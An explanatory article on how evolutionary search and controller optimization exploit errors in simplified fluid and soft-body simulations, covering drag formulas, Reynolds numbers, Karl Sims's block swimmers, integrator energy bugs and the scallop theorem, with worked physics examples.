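# How evolved creatures, controllers and optimized shapes exploit simplified models of fluids and soft bodies

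## What a simplified fluid or soft-body model leaves out

Since the early 1990s, researchers have used computers to design swimming, flying and crawling machines. A program proposes a body or a way of moving, tests it in a simulation, keeps it if it scores well, and repeats this thousands of times. In 1994, for example, the computer-graphics researcher Karl Sims evolved swimmers built from blocks. Water, air and soft flesh are hard to simulate because every part of them can move differently from its neighbours. To keep each test short, programmers usually approximate them with a few formulas, which are accurate for some motions and badly wrong for others. A long enough search can find designs that score well because of these errors.

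This matters in practice because people often use simulated evidence to decide what to build or switch on. According to the review *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), engineers train robots in simulation before deploying them and also use simulation to compare algorithms, but a controller can score very well simply by exploiting the simulator's inaccuracies. Running such a controller on real hardware can damage the robot, according to *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (2019).

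Checking whether a candidate has exploited a simplified model involves two models. The working model is the simplified simulation that scores candidates during the search. The reference model is a more complete simulation, or a physical experiment, used to check the candidates the search selected. They differ mostly because the working model leaves out parts of the physics.

### The full equations and what they cost

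The Navier–Stokes equations are the equations of motion of a viscous fluid, that is, one with internal friction. Their unknowns are the velocity $\mathbf{u}$ and the pressure $p$ at every point of the fluid and at every moment. For a fluid of density $\rho$ and viscosity $\eta$ that does not compress, they read

$$\rho\left(\frac{\partial \mathbf{u}}{\partial t}+\mathbf{u}\cdot\nabla\mathbf{u}\right)=-\nabla p+\eta\nabla^2\mathbf{u},\qquad \nabla\cdot\mathbf{u}=0.$$

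The left side of the first equation is mass times acceleration for a small parcel of fluid. The right side is the force from pressure differences plus the pull of neighbouring parcels moving at different speeds. The second equation requires as much fluid to enter any small region as leaves it. *The hydrodynamics of swimming microorganisms* (Lauga and Powers, 2008) explains how to find the force on a swimmer by solving for the velocity and pressure of the surrounding fluid, calculating the stress on each patch of the body's surface, and adding up the resulting forces. A formula that takes less computation gives the force directly, without solving for the flow.

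A computer cannot solve for the flow at every point, so it divides the fluid into small cells and repeatedly solves for velocity and pressure in all of them as simulated time advances. *Optimum control strategies for maximum thrust production in underwater undulatory swimming* (2023) describes a simulation of a single robotic fish in a two-dimensional tank of 100 by 20 centimetres. Even a coarse solution needed about 7,000 grid points and almost 40,000 unknowns, and the researchers used it to simulate a swimming command they had already found by other means. A three-dimensional simulation takes much more computation, because halving the cell size gives eight times as many cells and usually requires shorter time steps too. One run of this kind is feasible, but a search may require tens of thousands.

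*Fluid forces*, a chapter in the manual for the widely used robot simulator MuJoCo, explains that proper fluid simulation "would be too slow" for the simulator's intended uses, so its developers supply formulas instead.

### The Reynolds number

How much a formula can safely ignore depends above all on the Reynolds number, the ratio of inertial to viscous effects in a flow. NASA's *Reynolds Number Interactive Simulator* derives it in a few steps. Inertial forces go as density times velocity times the rate at which velocity changes over distance, roughly $\rho U\cdot U/L$ for a body of size $L$ moving at speed $U$. Viscous forces go as viscosity times the second rate of change, roughly $\eta U/L^2$. Dividing the first by the second leaves

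$$\mathrm{Re}=\frac{\rho U L}{\eta}=\frac{UL}{\nu},$$

where $\nu=\eta/\rho$, the kinematic viscosity, is about $10^{-6}$ m²/s for water. The number has no units, and it spans twelve powers of ten between a bacterium and an airliner.

| | Length | Speed | Kinematic viscosity | Reynolds number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* bacterium | 2 µm | 30 µm/s | 10⁻⁶ m²/s | 6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Very small fish | 1 cm | 1 cm/s | 10⁻⁶ m²/s | 100 |
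| Large fish | 1 m | 1 m/s | 10⁻⁶ m²/s | 1,000,000 |
| Airliner wing at cruise | 7 m | 250 m/s | 4 × 10⁻⁵ m²/s | about 40,000,000 |

The figures for the bacterium come from *An introduction to the hydrodynamics of locomotion on small scales* (Lauga, 2014). The other sizes and speeds are round numbers. Fish have two rows because they vary so widely. *Life at Low Reynolds Number* (Purcell, 1977) gives a Reynolds number of about 100 for a goldfish or tiny guppy, while Yates, in *American Scientist*, gives about a million for fish and humans. For the wing, the length is the chord, its width from front to back, and the viscosity is that of thin air at cruising height. The result agrees with the chord Reynolds number of 40 million for which NASA and its partners designed the Common Research Model, a standard airliner shape for testing.

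Swimmers at high and low Reynolds numbers coast very different distances when they suddenly stop moving their bodies. Lauga balances drag against deceleration and finds that a large swimmer in water coasts for about one body length. For a microorganism, the coasting distance in body lengths roughly equals the Reynolds number, which is close to zero. Purcell puts a bacterium's coast at about 0.1 ångström, less than the width of an atom.

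A bacterium's motion depends only on the forces acting on it at that moment. A formula that ignores past motion therefore loses very little accuracy for bacteria, although it can still be wrong if it also ignores how one part of the body stirs the fluid around another. Past motion matters more for fish, insects and aircraft, because the fluid they disturb keeps moving and can push back on them moments later.

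### Forces, and the formulas that stand in for them

A fluid acts on a body only through pressure and friction at the surface, but engineers use several terms to describe the effects. Pressure drag is the backward push on a body when the pressure on its front exceeds the pressure on its rear, as on a flat plate moving broadside. Skin friction is the drag from fluid sliding along the surface. Lift is the part of the force at right angles to the body's motion through the fluid. The wake is the disturbed fluid behind the body, which is often full of vortices and carries away momentum.

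A body that speeds up in a fluid must also speed up some of the fluid around it, so it behaves as if it were heavier. This extra inertia is called added mass. For a sphere, the formula in MuJoCo's manual gives an added mass of half the mass of the fluid displaced, so a sphere as dense as the fluid accelerates as if its mass were 50% greater. The effect vanishes at constant velocity, so it is easy to overlook in steady tests, but it is important for anything that flaps.

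The standard formula for drag at high Reynolds numbers is

$$F=\tfrac12\,\rho\,C_d\,A\,v^2,$$

where $A$ is a reference area, usually the body's frontal area, $v$ its speed relative to the fluid, and $C_d$ the drag coefficient, a pure number that depends on shape. Doubling the speed quadruples the drag. In very slow flow the law is different. A sphere of radius $a$ feels

$$F=6\pi\eta a v,$$

so that doubling the speed only doubles the drag, and the density of the fluid drops out altogether.

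The drag coefficient, $C_d$, accounts for much of the physics in the fast-flow law. NASA explains in its teaching material that the effects of viscosity and compressibility on drag all go into this coefficient, and their effects on lift go into a lift coefficient. Both coefficients are usually measured or calculated for a given shape at a given angle in steady flow, so they can change when those conditions change. Fluid sticks to a moving surface and forms a thin boundary layer, which can separate from the body and in effect change its shape. NASA describes a flow at a Reynolds number of 10 million as essentially free of viscosity, but still calls the boundary layer very important for drag. Small changes in shape or angle can determine where the layer separates. An optimizer constantly makes such changes, but a model with a fixed coefficient leaves out their effect on drag or lift.

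MuJoCo's two fluid models each replace the fluid with a few formulas. The simpler one treats every body as a box. Along each axis it applies a drag of $2\rho\,r_j r_k v^2$, where $r_j$ and $r_k$ are the half-widths of the face that meets the flow, and it adds a slow-flow term for an equivalent sphere. The face has area $4r_jr_k$, so this is the standard drag law with $C_d=1$ for every box, regardless of its thickness or speed. The second model treats bodies as ellipsoids and includes lift and added mass, with five coefficients that the user can tune. The manual says that drag terms need such tuning even for simple shapes, and that the developers chose viscous terms that may overestimate the energy a body loses. Overestimating this loss is safer than underestimating it, but it doesn't guarantee realistic results for any particular stroke.

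The manual calls both models stateless, meaning that the program stores nothing about the fluid. Even wind is only a single velocity that the program subtracts from the body's velocity. The models therefore produce no wake. A fin that sweeps back through the place it just left meets undisturbed water, and so does a second swimmer directly behind the first. A real fin meets the vortices it has just shed, which may help or hinder it.

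### Who pushes whom

Formulas of this kind give one-way coupling, in which the fluid pushes on the body but the body never moves the fluid. A simulated swimmer can therefore gain forward momentum without any water gaining backward momentum. In two-way coupling, the body and fluid push on each other, and any momentum one loses, the other gains. Added-mass terms imitate part of this exchange. The robot simulator Gazebo accepts added mass as a set of fixed numbers entered by the user. Entering them in two places counts the forces twice, according to its documentation. Fixed numbers can make a body behave as if it were heavier in water, but they don't create a current.

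*Aquarium* (Lee, Michelis and colleagues, 2023) uses a fuller model. It solves the Navier–Stokes equations in two dimensions and requires the fluid at the robot's surface to move with that surface. Two-way coupling can still vary in how closely it links the fluid and robot calculations. *Realizing Robotic Swimming with Unified Fluid-Robot Multiphysics* (2025) points out that Aquarium leaves the robot's own motion to a separate solver, which can make a simulation unstable, and proposes solving for fluid and robot together. It also reports that smoothed-particle hydrodynamics, which represents a fluid as a cloud of moving particles, introduces extra damping, and that a neural network other researchers trained to predict forces on soft swimmers was generally inaccurate on new shapes and flows. A reference model is better than the working model but may still have serious errors, and if it shares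 the error in question, it will confirm a bad design.

### Bodies made of springs, cubes or particles

A soft body is hard to model for the same reason as a fluid, because it can stretch and bend at every point. The crudest model is a set of point masses joined by springs. It resists deformation only along the springs, so their placement determines whether the body keeps its volume or collapses flat. The body can also be built from voxels, small cubes that each have their own stiffness and may swell or shrink on command. The material point method carries the mass on particles and computes the forces on a background grid. Slender animals can be modelled more simply. *Optimum control strategies for maximum thrust production in underwater undulatory swimming* treats its fish as a single flexible beam with a set stiffness and internal friction. All of these models lose detail finer than the spring,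 cube or grid cell. They can also behave in ways that real flesh cannot. Two parts of a body may pass through each other if the program does not test for contact, and a stiff spring can gain energy that nothing supplied if the time step is too long.

### Telling an exploit from an ordinary error

Search here means any procedure that tries many designs or controllers in the working model and keeps the best-scoring ones. Evolution copies the better candidates with random changes. Reinforcement learning adjusts a controller by trial and reward. Gradient descent computes which small change would raise the score and makes it. All three use the scores of earlier candidates to choose the next one. *Crossing the Reality Gap* (2013) explains that search is run in simulation because testing every candidate on a real robot takes too much time and equipment, but that simulation often yields solutions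 the real device cannot use.

A poor result on the real device does not by itself show that the search exploited anything. Every working model is wrong about every design to some extent. A thin filament that waves in slow flow makes a good example, because its whole theory fits on one line. Such a filament meets more drag when it moves sideways than when it moves lengthwise, and sperm cells swim by means of that difference. Lauga derives the swimming speed $U$ as a fraction of the speed $V$ at which the wave travels along the filament:

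$$\frac{U}{V}=\frac{(1-\gamma)(1-\beta)}{1+\beta(\gamma-1)}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is lengthwise drag divided by sideways drag, and $\beta$ is a number between 0 and 1 that falls as the wave gets steeper. In theory, sideways drag is about twice lengthwise drag, so $\gamma=\tfrac12$. A tall wave, as high from peak to trough as it is long ($\beta\approx0.30$), then gives a speed of 0.41, and a wave one third as high ($\beta\approx0.69$) gives 0.24. But Purcell found that sideways drag was nearer 1.5 than 2 times lengthwise drag in the models he tested. With a ratio of 1.5, the formula gives 0.26 and 0.13. Both strokes lose about two fifths of their predicted speed, but the tall wave is still faster, so a search that relied on the model would have picked the right stroke despite this error.

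An exploit is a design or behaviour whose score in the working model comes from that model's error and disappears in the reference. The test for one is therefore a comparison of gaps. Write $W(d)$ for the score of design $d$ in the working model and $R(d)$ for its score in the reference model. The gap is

$$g(d)=W(d)-R(d).$$

The selected design is an exploit if its gap is much larger than the gap for ordinary designs, such as those drawn by hand or generated at random. Where the model's error is proportional, as with the filament, the gaps should be expressed as fractions of the score. Otherwise the tall wave would look suspect (a gap of 0.15 against 0.11) merely because it is faster. What counts as "much larger" is a matter of judgement. Some excess is likely even without a dramatic flaw in the model, because picking the highest score favours designs whose scores the model happens to overestimate.

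Identifying an exploit requires knowing how far both optimized and unselected controllers fall short of their simulated performance, but published checks often report only the first. *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* (2013) describes an experiment in which a four-legged robot, using a controller optimized only in simulation, covered 1.29 metres in ten seconds in simulation and 0.41 metres in reality. The gap is large, but unselected controllers might have fallen short by as much. The same experimenters went on to run a few candidates on the physical robot during the search and measure how far each one's behaviour differed from the simulation, which is closer to the evidence required.

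Checking a selected design against the one it was meant to improve on has three possible outcomes. The gain may be false, meaning that the new design beats the old one in the working model but not in the reference model. The gain may be real only at the tested condition. For example, a search that scores a wing at Mach 0.85 and one value of lift could find a shape that has less drag there but more drag at slightly different speeds. In that case the model's physics may be sound, and the fault is that the score covered only one condition. Or the gain may hold in the reference model over the range of conditions the design will meet, even if it is smaller than the search predicted. Running both designs in the reference model at the tested condition will expose a false gain. Telling the other two outcomes apart takes more runs at nearby speeds, angles or Reynolds numbers.

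## Block swimmers evolved under a per-face drag rule

Karl Sims's 1994 creatures are rigid rectangular blocks connected by joints, and both the body and the circuit that drives it evolved. Sims worked in computer graphics, where animators wanted believable movement without having to specify every motion by hand. He simulated water with only one simple force, and other researchers used close variants of it for more than twenty years.

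### How Sims bred a swimmer

A creature's genes form a graph, a set of nodes linked by arrows. Each node gives one block's dimensions, the type of joint that attaches it to the previous block, and how far that joint can turn. Each arrow sets where the next block attaches and at what angle and scale. A node can point back to itself, which can produce a chain of similar segments, and two arrows to the same node can produce matching flippers. Each node also contains a smaller graph for a control circuit, whose elements read joint angles, combine numbers or generate regular waves. The circuit's output sets the force at the joint. Sims capped this force in proportion to the cross-section of the blocks, since a thicker muscle can pull harder.

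A run typically had 300 creatures. The program scored each one's swimming speed over about ten seconds in simulated water. Sims measured the greatest distance from the starting point, so that swimming in circles scored poorly, and gave extra weight to speed near the end of the test, so that a single push at the start was not enough. The best fifth survived, and their offspring replaced the rest. Each offspring was either a copy of one parent with random changes or a combination of two parents. Sims inspected the winners after 50 to 100 generations.

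A run of 100 generations took around three hours on 32 processors of a Connection Machine CM-5, a parallel supercomputer. Each run included up to 30,000 tests, so a test took roughly twelve seconds of processor time, about as long as the swim itself. A solver that computed the water's motion could not have run each test that quickly.

### The water rule

Sims made water by switching off gravity and adding a resisting force to every exposed moving surface. The force acts against the part of the surface's velocity that is perpendicular to it, in proportion to the surface's area and to that perpendicular speed. For face $i$,

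$$\mathbf{F}_i=-k\,A_i\,(\mathbf{v}_i\cdot\mathbf{n}_i)\,\mathbf{n}_i,$$

where $A_i$ is the area of the face, $\mathbf{v}_i$ its velocity, $\mathbf{n}_i$ a vector of length one pointing straight out of it, and $k$ a constant. The fluid itself never moves. Sims called the rule a simple approximation but considered it sufficient for swimming and paddling that look realistic. For an animation that is the right standard. It implies little about whether the creatures' speeds were right, or whether the fastest creature in the simulation would also be the fastest in water.

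One property of the rule limits the damage it can do. Multiplying the force on a face by its velocity gives the rate at which the water supplies energy to that face:

$$\mathbf{F}_i\cdot\mathbf{v}_i=-k\,A_i\,(\mathbf{v}_i\cdot\mathbf{n}_i)^2.$$

This is never positive, so Sims's water can take energy from a creature but can't give it any. If a swimmer moves with more energy than its muscles supply, it must be getting the extra energy from a fault elsewhere in the program.

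The rule can still misjudge how much effort a stroke takes. For example, a creature might paddle with a flipper 0.2 metres long, 0.1 metres wide and 0.02 metres thick, sweeping it backwards broadside, then turning it and bringing it forward edge-on. At a given speed, the rule bases resistance only on the area of the faces that meet the water.

| Direction of motion | Leading face, flipper 20 mm thick | Leading face, flipper 2 mm thick |
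|---|---|---|
| Broadside | 0.02 m² | 0.02 m² |
| Edge-on, across the width | 0.004 m² | 0.0004 m² |
| End-on, along the length | 0.002 m² | 0.0002 m² |

The thick flipper meets five times as much resistance broadside as edge-on, and the thin one fifty times as much. The trailing face moves too, which doubles every force but leaves the ratios unchanged. The ratio is the flipper's width divided by its thickness, so it grows without limit as the flipper thins. A flipper of zero thickness would meet no resistance when it returned edge-on. In real water, friction along its two broad sides would still slow it, but the rule has no skin friction because motion parallel to a surface produces no drag.

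How much the missing friction matters depends on the Reynolds number. In very slow flow the error is very large. Textbook theory gives an infinitely thin disc two thirds as much resistance edge-on as broadside, so thinning a disc can never push the ratio of broadside to edge-on drag above 1.5. The rule is much more accurate in fast flow. For the flipper above, moving at 1 metre per second in water, the standard formula for a smooth boundary layer gives about 0.08 newtons of friction on the two sides, against roughly 12 newtons of broadside drag. Friction alone would therefore cap the ratio at about 140, which Sims's rule exceeds only if the flipper is thinner than 0.7 millimetres. Oddly, Sims made his force proportional to speed, which is the law for slow flow, where leaving out friction causes the most error.

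Long, slender swimmers have more to gain from the missing friction. Lauga's formula for a waving filament shows how much. With no lengthwise drag, its drag ratio $\gamma$ is zero, and the swimming speed as a fraction of the wave speed becomes

$$\frac{U}{V}=\frac{1-\beta}{1-\beta}=1$$

for every wave, tall or shallow. The body slides along its own curved track like a train on rails, each piece moving only lengthwise and so meeting no resistance. Sims's blocks would fall short of this limit, since a chain of straight blocks cannot follow a curve exactly and the front and back ends still meet the water. But the thinner the segments, the closer they could come.

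Sims found several many-jointed "watersnakes" that swam with a sinusoidal wave, along with many simple paddlers and tail-waggers, some creatures with sculling limbs and some with many similar flippers. Real snakes and eels also swim with such a wave, so the watersnakes' form alone is no evidence of an exploit. Their speeds would help, but Sims did not set out to present that kind of result. In *Karl Sims -- Virtual Creatures*, the biologist Tom Ray (1997) remarked that Sims had presented his results "in the style of natural history", describing a variety of forms and behaviours instead of plotting how performance improved. Without the scores, we cannot compare the creatures' performance in Sims's model with their performance in a better one.

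### Free energy from the integrator

The exploit that Sims's swimmers are known for came from numerical errors rather than the drag rule. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), which collects such stories from the researchers involved and has Sims as a co-author, reports that his simulator at first advanced time with Euler's method. This method was adequate for ordinary motion but accumulated errors when parts moved fast. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, and the errors added energy that their muscles had not produced, so they shot through the water at unrealistic speeds.

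Euler's method calculates the forces at the start of each time step and assumes that they stay constant until the next one. A single block slowing down in Sims's water shows how this can create energy. (The example is an illustration, not a reconstruction of Sims's code.) If the block has mass $m$ and total resisting area $A$, and the time step is $\Delta t$, Euler's method gives

$$v_{\text{new}}=v\,(1-r),\qquad r=\frac{kA\,\Delta t}{m}.$$

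The exact answer is $v\,e^{-r}$. At $r=0.25$, Euler's method leaves the block with 0.75 of its original speed, close to the exact 0.78. Shrinking the block to a tenth of its size in every direction divides its area by 100 and its mass by 1,000, so $r$ rises to 2.5. The block should then almost stop within one step, but Euler's method gives $-1.5v$. The block reverses and moves one and a half times as fast as before, with more than double the kinetic energy. Ten such steps would multiply its speed by almost 58.

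A drag rule that should only remove energy may therefore add it if the time steps are too long, especially for small parts. The twitching exploited this error in the numerical integration. A better fluid model might have failed in the same way with the same integrator. Rerunning the simulation with the same drag rule and a shorter time step would probably have revealed the exploit, and would have taken far less computation than solving for the flow. By the time Sims published, his simulator used a Runge–Kutta–Fehlberg method, which estimates its error at each step and adjusts the step length. It typically took one to five steps for every thirtieth of a second.

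Other simulators had similar trouble. In one, soft robots evolved by Cheney and colleagues vibrated their way across the ground. In 1999 and early 2000, Taylor and Massey rebuilt Sims's system on ordinary PCs with a commercial physics engine. *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers* reports that they generally used a fixed time step of 0.05 seconds and still got creatures whose movements were too violent for the engine to resolve. Numerical errors built up until the body parts flew off in random directions. Taylor and Massey therefore stopped any test that produced too many engine warnings and rejected creatures with implausibly high velocities. These checks catch such failures but could miss a creature that gains only a little energy from numerical errors on each stroke.

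### The creature that hit itself with its paddles

A second story about Sims's work is harder to verify. In *The Power of Simulation*, an essay on the cultural meaning of the creatures, the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles says that some of them grew paddle-like appendages and moved by hitting themselves with them, thanks to a bug in how the program conserved momentum. She gives no source for the paddles. She then quotes Sims's 1994 warning that evolution would inevitably find any bug that leaked energy, even round-off error, but he was not describing a particular creature.

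Witham (1997) gave a version of the story without paddles in *The cube-alife is Karl Sims'*, a mailing-list post dated 24 December 1997. According to the post, creatures could gain momentum by "clacking two parts together", and Sims discovered the bug this way. This account is also second-hand.

The closest first-hand account, from Lehman and colleagues, describes creatures that jumped by touching the corners of two of their body parts together in a particular way, which triggered an error in the collision code and threw them into the air. Hayles and Witham may well have been retelling this bug, with the paddles added or remembered from another creature. The same fault may also have appeared in the swimming runs without anyone writing it down at the time. Sims's web page for his 1994 video, *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, links to a reel of "bloopers" in which creatures found unexpected ways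 to cheat, so he saw more such tricks than he described in print. Either way, a creature that propels itself by colliding with itself is exploiting the contact code, so the story should not be cited as a failure of simulated water.

### Bars, cylinders and sticks

Jeffrey Ventrella, an artificial-life programmer, used a rule much like Sims's for his "swimbots", two-dimensional creatures with two to eight bars whose joints each swing back and forth as a sine wave. Ventrella (1998), in *Attractiveness vs. Efficiency*, states that he modelled no fluid dynamics. The bars move within a fixed fluid, and a force acts on each bar perpendicular to its long axis, proportional to the sine of the angle between that axis and the bar's velocity. If the force also grows with speed, as seems to be intended, this is Sims's rule without the end faces. A bar moving lengthwise has an angle of zero, so it meets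 no resistance, however thick it is. In *Sexual Swimmers*, which describes an earlier version, the bodies were made of line segments and the program also calculated no flow.

Swimbots also differ from Sims's creatures in how they use energy. A Sims creature has limited muscle force, but a swimbot's joints have unlimited strength and follow their sine waves against any resistance. A swimbot uses energy to turn its joints and sweep bars through the fluid, and when it runs low it has to find food before it can look for a mate. Swimbots reproduce if they can reach a partner, or if they are attractive enough for a good swimmer to come to them, and no one scores them directly. Ventrella's later overview, *Animated Artificial Life*, describes this version as having deeper physics and conserved energy. Tracking energy use penalizes wasteful strokes, but it can't correct the drag rule, because a lengthwise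 glide that meets no resistance uses no energy on friction.

Taylor and Massey replaced Sims's blocks with round-ended cylinders, which made collisions easier to detect. Each cylinder felt a drag proportional to the square of the velocity component perpendicular to its long axis. This square law is the usual one for fast flow, and it can let a quick push outweigh a slow return along the same path. Lengthwise drag was again zero for every part, so a cylinder gliding exactly along its own axis would never slow down. Under such a rule, the result for the waving filament holds whether drag grows with speed or with its square, because a body that slides along its own track has no sideways velocity and so feels no drag in either case. A large proportion of the swimmers Taylor and Massey evolved were snake-like.

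The evidence is too thin to conclude that the missing friction produced the snakes. Chains of similar parts are easy to encode in Sims's type of gene graph, and Taylor and Massey deliberately favoured wave generators in the first random circuits. They also looked at runs after a few generations and continued only those that seemed interesting. A fair test would repeat the evolution with some lengthwise drag added and count how many snakes still appeared.

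Some of the reported cheats exploited the scoring. One type of creature gave a single strong push and then drifted to a halt. It beat the mostly helpless creatures of the first generations, and the population often got stuck there, even when later movement counted for more. Another type started tightly folded and then unfolded in one direction, which shifted its centre of mass and so counted as distance travelled. Both cheats could work even with accurate physics. A real swimmer that pushed off once and drifted would earn the same undeserved credit if the test was short enough.

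Framsticks, a system by Maciej Komosinski and colleagues, evolves bodies of connected sticks together with the neural networks that control them. Its designers wrote their own physics and modelled each stick as a pair of flexibly joined particles. Taylor and Massey list it among the systems that had produced both swimmers and crawlers, but their short description does not give the force law for its water, so it is unclear whether the arguments about missing friction apply to it.

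Per-face drag was still in use in 2017, when *Evolving soft locomotion in aquatic and terrestrial environments* applied it to robots built from soft cubes. The program computes the drag on each exposed facet of the surface, with a fixed drag coefficient of 1.5, and applies it to the cubes underneath. Drag is the only fluid force in the model, which leaves out inertial and viscous terms that the researchers call very relevant to locomotion in a fluid.

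### Putting moving water back

Thirteen years after Sims's paper, Usami simulated Sims's creature model swimming with hydrodynamics. Usami found that the creature could not move through water without the accompanying motion of the fluid, and that water's physical properties strictly constrain the structure of a swimming body. These findings directly challenge Sims's drag rule, under which the water never moves. Showing that Sims's evolution selected badly would also require running his winners and some ordinary block creatures in both water models and comparing how much speed each lost under hydrodynamics.

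An earlier project of Usami's better illustrates what a per-face rule would miss. The *2003 Fiscal Year Annual Research Report* (2003) describes simulations of Anomalocaris, a large Cambrian sea animal with rows of overlapping fins along its sides. The simulations treat the fluid as moving particles, a method the 2007 paper also cites. They represent the animal's fourteen pairs of fins as fourteen separate straight lines in a two-dimensional fluid. Of the fin movements tried, a travelling wave gave the most speed for the energy used.

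The project then lengthened the lines step by step. At first speed rose roughly in proportion to length, and the ratio of speed to energy stayed constant. When the lines became long enough to join into one continuous surface, both speed and the ratio of speed to energy jumped.

A rule like Sims's has no obvious way to produce that jump. It computes the force on each fin from that fin's own area and motion, so closing the last gap would add only the resistance of the last sliver of fin. In a moving fluid, closing the gap also stops water from slipping through it. A search under per-face drag might therefore overlook the benefit of a continuous fin. It might also place one flipper directly behind another, because the rule would compute the rear flipper's thrust as if the water there were undisturbed. The rule allows both mistakes, but neither is a documented exploit of Sims's model.

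Nakamura, Suzuki and colleagues (2009), in *Acquisition of Swimming Behavior on Artificial Creature in Virtual Water Environment*, also objected that studies like Sims's had modelled the influence of the environment too simply. They built a fuller model with buoyancy and water drag, and creatures evolved in it also learned to swim. Their result doesn't show whether the designs favoured by Sims's rule would have done well there.

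Usami's simulation appears to be the only hydrodynamic check on any of these early creatures. Ventrella measured his swimbots' efficiency within their own simulated physics, and Taylor and Massey's safeguards were for numerical stability. Of the five projects in Taylor and Massey's survey, Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack's had already turned evolved designs into real robots, but those robots crawled on land.

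## Back-and-forth strokes in a drag model and in a particle fluid

Sims's creatures could turn a flipper edge-on for its return stroke. A paddle that cannot turn has to return broadside along the same path. Whether it can drive a body forward depends on how drag grows with speed, how heavy the body is, and how the water moves between strokes. If a simplified model gets one of these wrong, a stroke that works in the model can fail in real water, and vice versa.

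### The scallop theorem

In a fluid so viscous that inertia has no effect, a swimmer makes no net progress with a reciprocal stroke, a cycle of shapes that looks the same when run backwards, whatever the speed of each half. Purcell stated this result, known as the scallop theorem, in his 1977 lecture on life at low Reynolds number. His example was an imaginary microscopic scallop with one hinge, which can only open and close. It ends each cycle exactly where it began, even if it snaps shut and opens slowly. Lauga and Powers point out that real scallops swim at high Reynolds number, where the theorem does not apply.

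Purcell gave no formal proof, but the idea behind one is short. Without inertia, the forces on the swimmer balance at every moment, and viscous forces are proportional to speed. If the hinge angle $\theta$ changes at the rate $\dot\theta$, the scallop's speed must therefore have the form $V=F(\theta)\,\dot\theta$, where $F$ depends only on its shape. The distance it travels in one cycle is

$$\int V\,dt=\int F(\theta)\,\dot\theta\,dt=\int F(\theta)\,d\theta=0,$$

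because the angle returns to its starting value. Time drops out of the calculation. Closing twice as fast doubles the speed but halves the time, so the scallop covers the same distance.

Chambrion and Munnier (2010), in *Generalized Scallop Theorem for Linear Swimmers*, extend the argument to any body whose velocity is proportional to how fast it changes shape. Such a body follows the same path however fast it goes through a given sequence of shapes. A reciprocal stroke goes through a sequence of shapes and then back through them, so the body retraces its path. They also show that, under some symmetry assumptions, the theorem holds in a frictionless fluid without vortices if the body and fluid start at rest. A body in such a fluid has added mass, so including added mass in a model is not enough to give a reciprocal stroke net movement.

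*Life around the scallop theorem* (Lauga, 2010) lists the conditions for Purcell's version. A single swimmer must make a reciprocal motion in an unbounded, still fluid, with no inertia and no outside force. The fluid must also be Newtonian, meaning its viscosity does not depend on how fast it is sheared. Stationary walls do not affect the result, but breaking any of the other conditions may let a swimmer move.

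Flexibility can let a back-and-forth stroke produce net motion. A rigid filament moved up and down at one end makes no net progress, but a flexible one bends one way on the upstroke and the other way on the downstroke, so its shapes no longer repeat in reverse. Two reciprocal swimmers that beat out of step can also move each other, although the effect falls off at least as fast as the cube of the distance between them. In some polymer solutions, fast shearing lowers the viscosity, so the speed of each half-stroke affects how far the swimmer moves.

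Inertia also breaks the theorem, and how much inertia is needed depends on the swimmer's symmetry. According to Lauga, experiments and models show that symmetric flappers start to travel only above a Reynolds number of around one. Asymmetric bodies can move with any amount of inertia, although very slowly when it is small.

The inertia may belong to the body instead of the fluid. Gonzalez-Rodriguez and Lauga (2008), in *Reciprocal locomotion of dense swimmers in Stokes flow*, analyse a dense, scallop-like swimmer made of two hinged rods, with drag strictly proportional to speed. It moves hinge first, and for a given stroke its speed is proportional to its density as long as the effect of density is small. The drag on the rods changes as they open and close, but their momentum delays their response to it, so the two halves of the stroke no longer cancel.

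This calculation ignores the flow that each rod creates around the other, so it is itself a simple drag model. The calculation still gives a net speed without lengthwise drag, as under Sims's rule. Sims's creatures had mass and could change the angle of their faces, so the scallop theorem did not strictly apply to them even though their drag was linear.

*The Scallop Theorem and Swimming at the Mesoscale* (Hubert, Trosman and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated propulsion by body inertia. The researchers placed pairs of metal beads, with radii of 0.4 to 0.8 millimetres, on the surface of water and used an oscillating magnetic field to move the beads together and apart. Pairs of equal size made no net progress, but unequal pairs moved towards the smaller bead at up to 15 micrometres per second, even though the Reynolds number of the flow was only about 0.01. The larger bead coasted longer after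 each push, which put the two beads' movements slightly out of step.

### A hull with one sliding paddle

A boat with one sliding paddle shows when a drag formula lets a back-and-forth stroke produce thrust. The hull moves at speed $V$, and the underwater paddle slides along it at speed $\dot s$, so the paddle moves through the water at speed $V+\dot s$. The paddle never turns, and both drag coefficients are constant.

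If nothing has inertia and drag is linear, with coefficient $a$ for the hull and $b$ for the paddle, the two drag forces must cancel:

$$aV+b(V+\dot s)=0,\qquad V=-\frac{b}{a+b}\,\dot s.$$

The hull moves forward by a fixed fraction of the paddle's backward slide, then moves back the same distance when the paddle returns, so its net displacement is zero.

Quadratic drag gives the same result as long as there is still no inertia. With coefficients $A$ and $B$,

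$$A\,V|V|+B\,(V+\dot s)|V+\dot s|=0,\qquad V=-\frac{\sqrt B}{\sqrt A+\sqrt B}\,\dot s.$$

The hull's speed is again proportional to the paddle's. If the two coefficients are equal, a 10-centimetre slide moves the hull 5 centimetres, whether the slide takes a tenth of a second or an hour.

The cancellation fails if drag on the hull and drag on the paddle depend differently on speed. For example, suppose the hull has linear drag with a coefficient of 5 kg/s and the paddle has quadratic drag with a coefficient of 5 kg/m. Sliding the paddle back 10 centimetres at 1 m/s moves the hull forward 3.8 centimetres. Returning the paddle at 0.25 m/s moves the hull back only 1.7 centimetres, so the hull gains 2.1 centimetres per cycle without any inertia. MuJoCo's box model applies both linear and quadratic drag to every body, so it can produce a similar effect when the balance between the two terms differs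 between bodies.

Now suppose the hull is so heavy that it barely moves during a single stroke. It starts from rest, and drag is quadratic. The paddle slides back a distance $L$ at speed $u_1$, which takes a time $L/u_1$, and pushes the hull forward with a force $Bu_1^2$. The impulse, force multiplied by time, is $BLu_1$. Returning at speed $u_2$ takes away $BLu_2$, which leaves

$$J=BL(u_1-u_2).$$

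A square paddle 10 centimetres on a side, with a drag coefficient $C_d$ of 1 in water, has $B=5$ kg/m. With $L=0.1$ m, a push at 1 m/s supplies 0.5 N·s and a return at 0.25 m/s takes away 0.125 N·s. The net impulse of 0.375 N·s per cycle would give a 100-kilogram hull a speed of nearly 4 mm/s on the first cycle.

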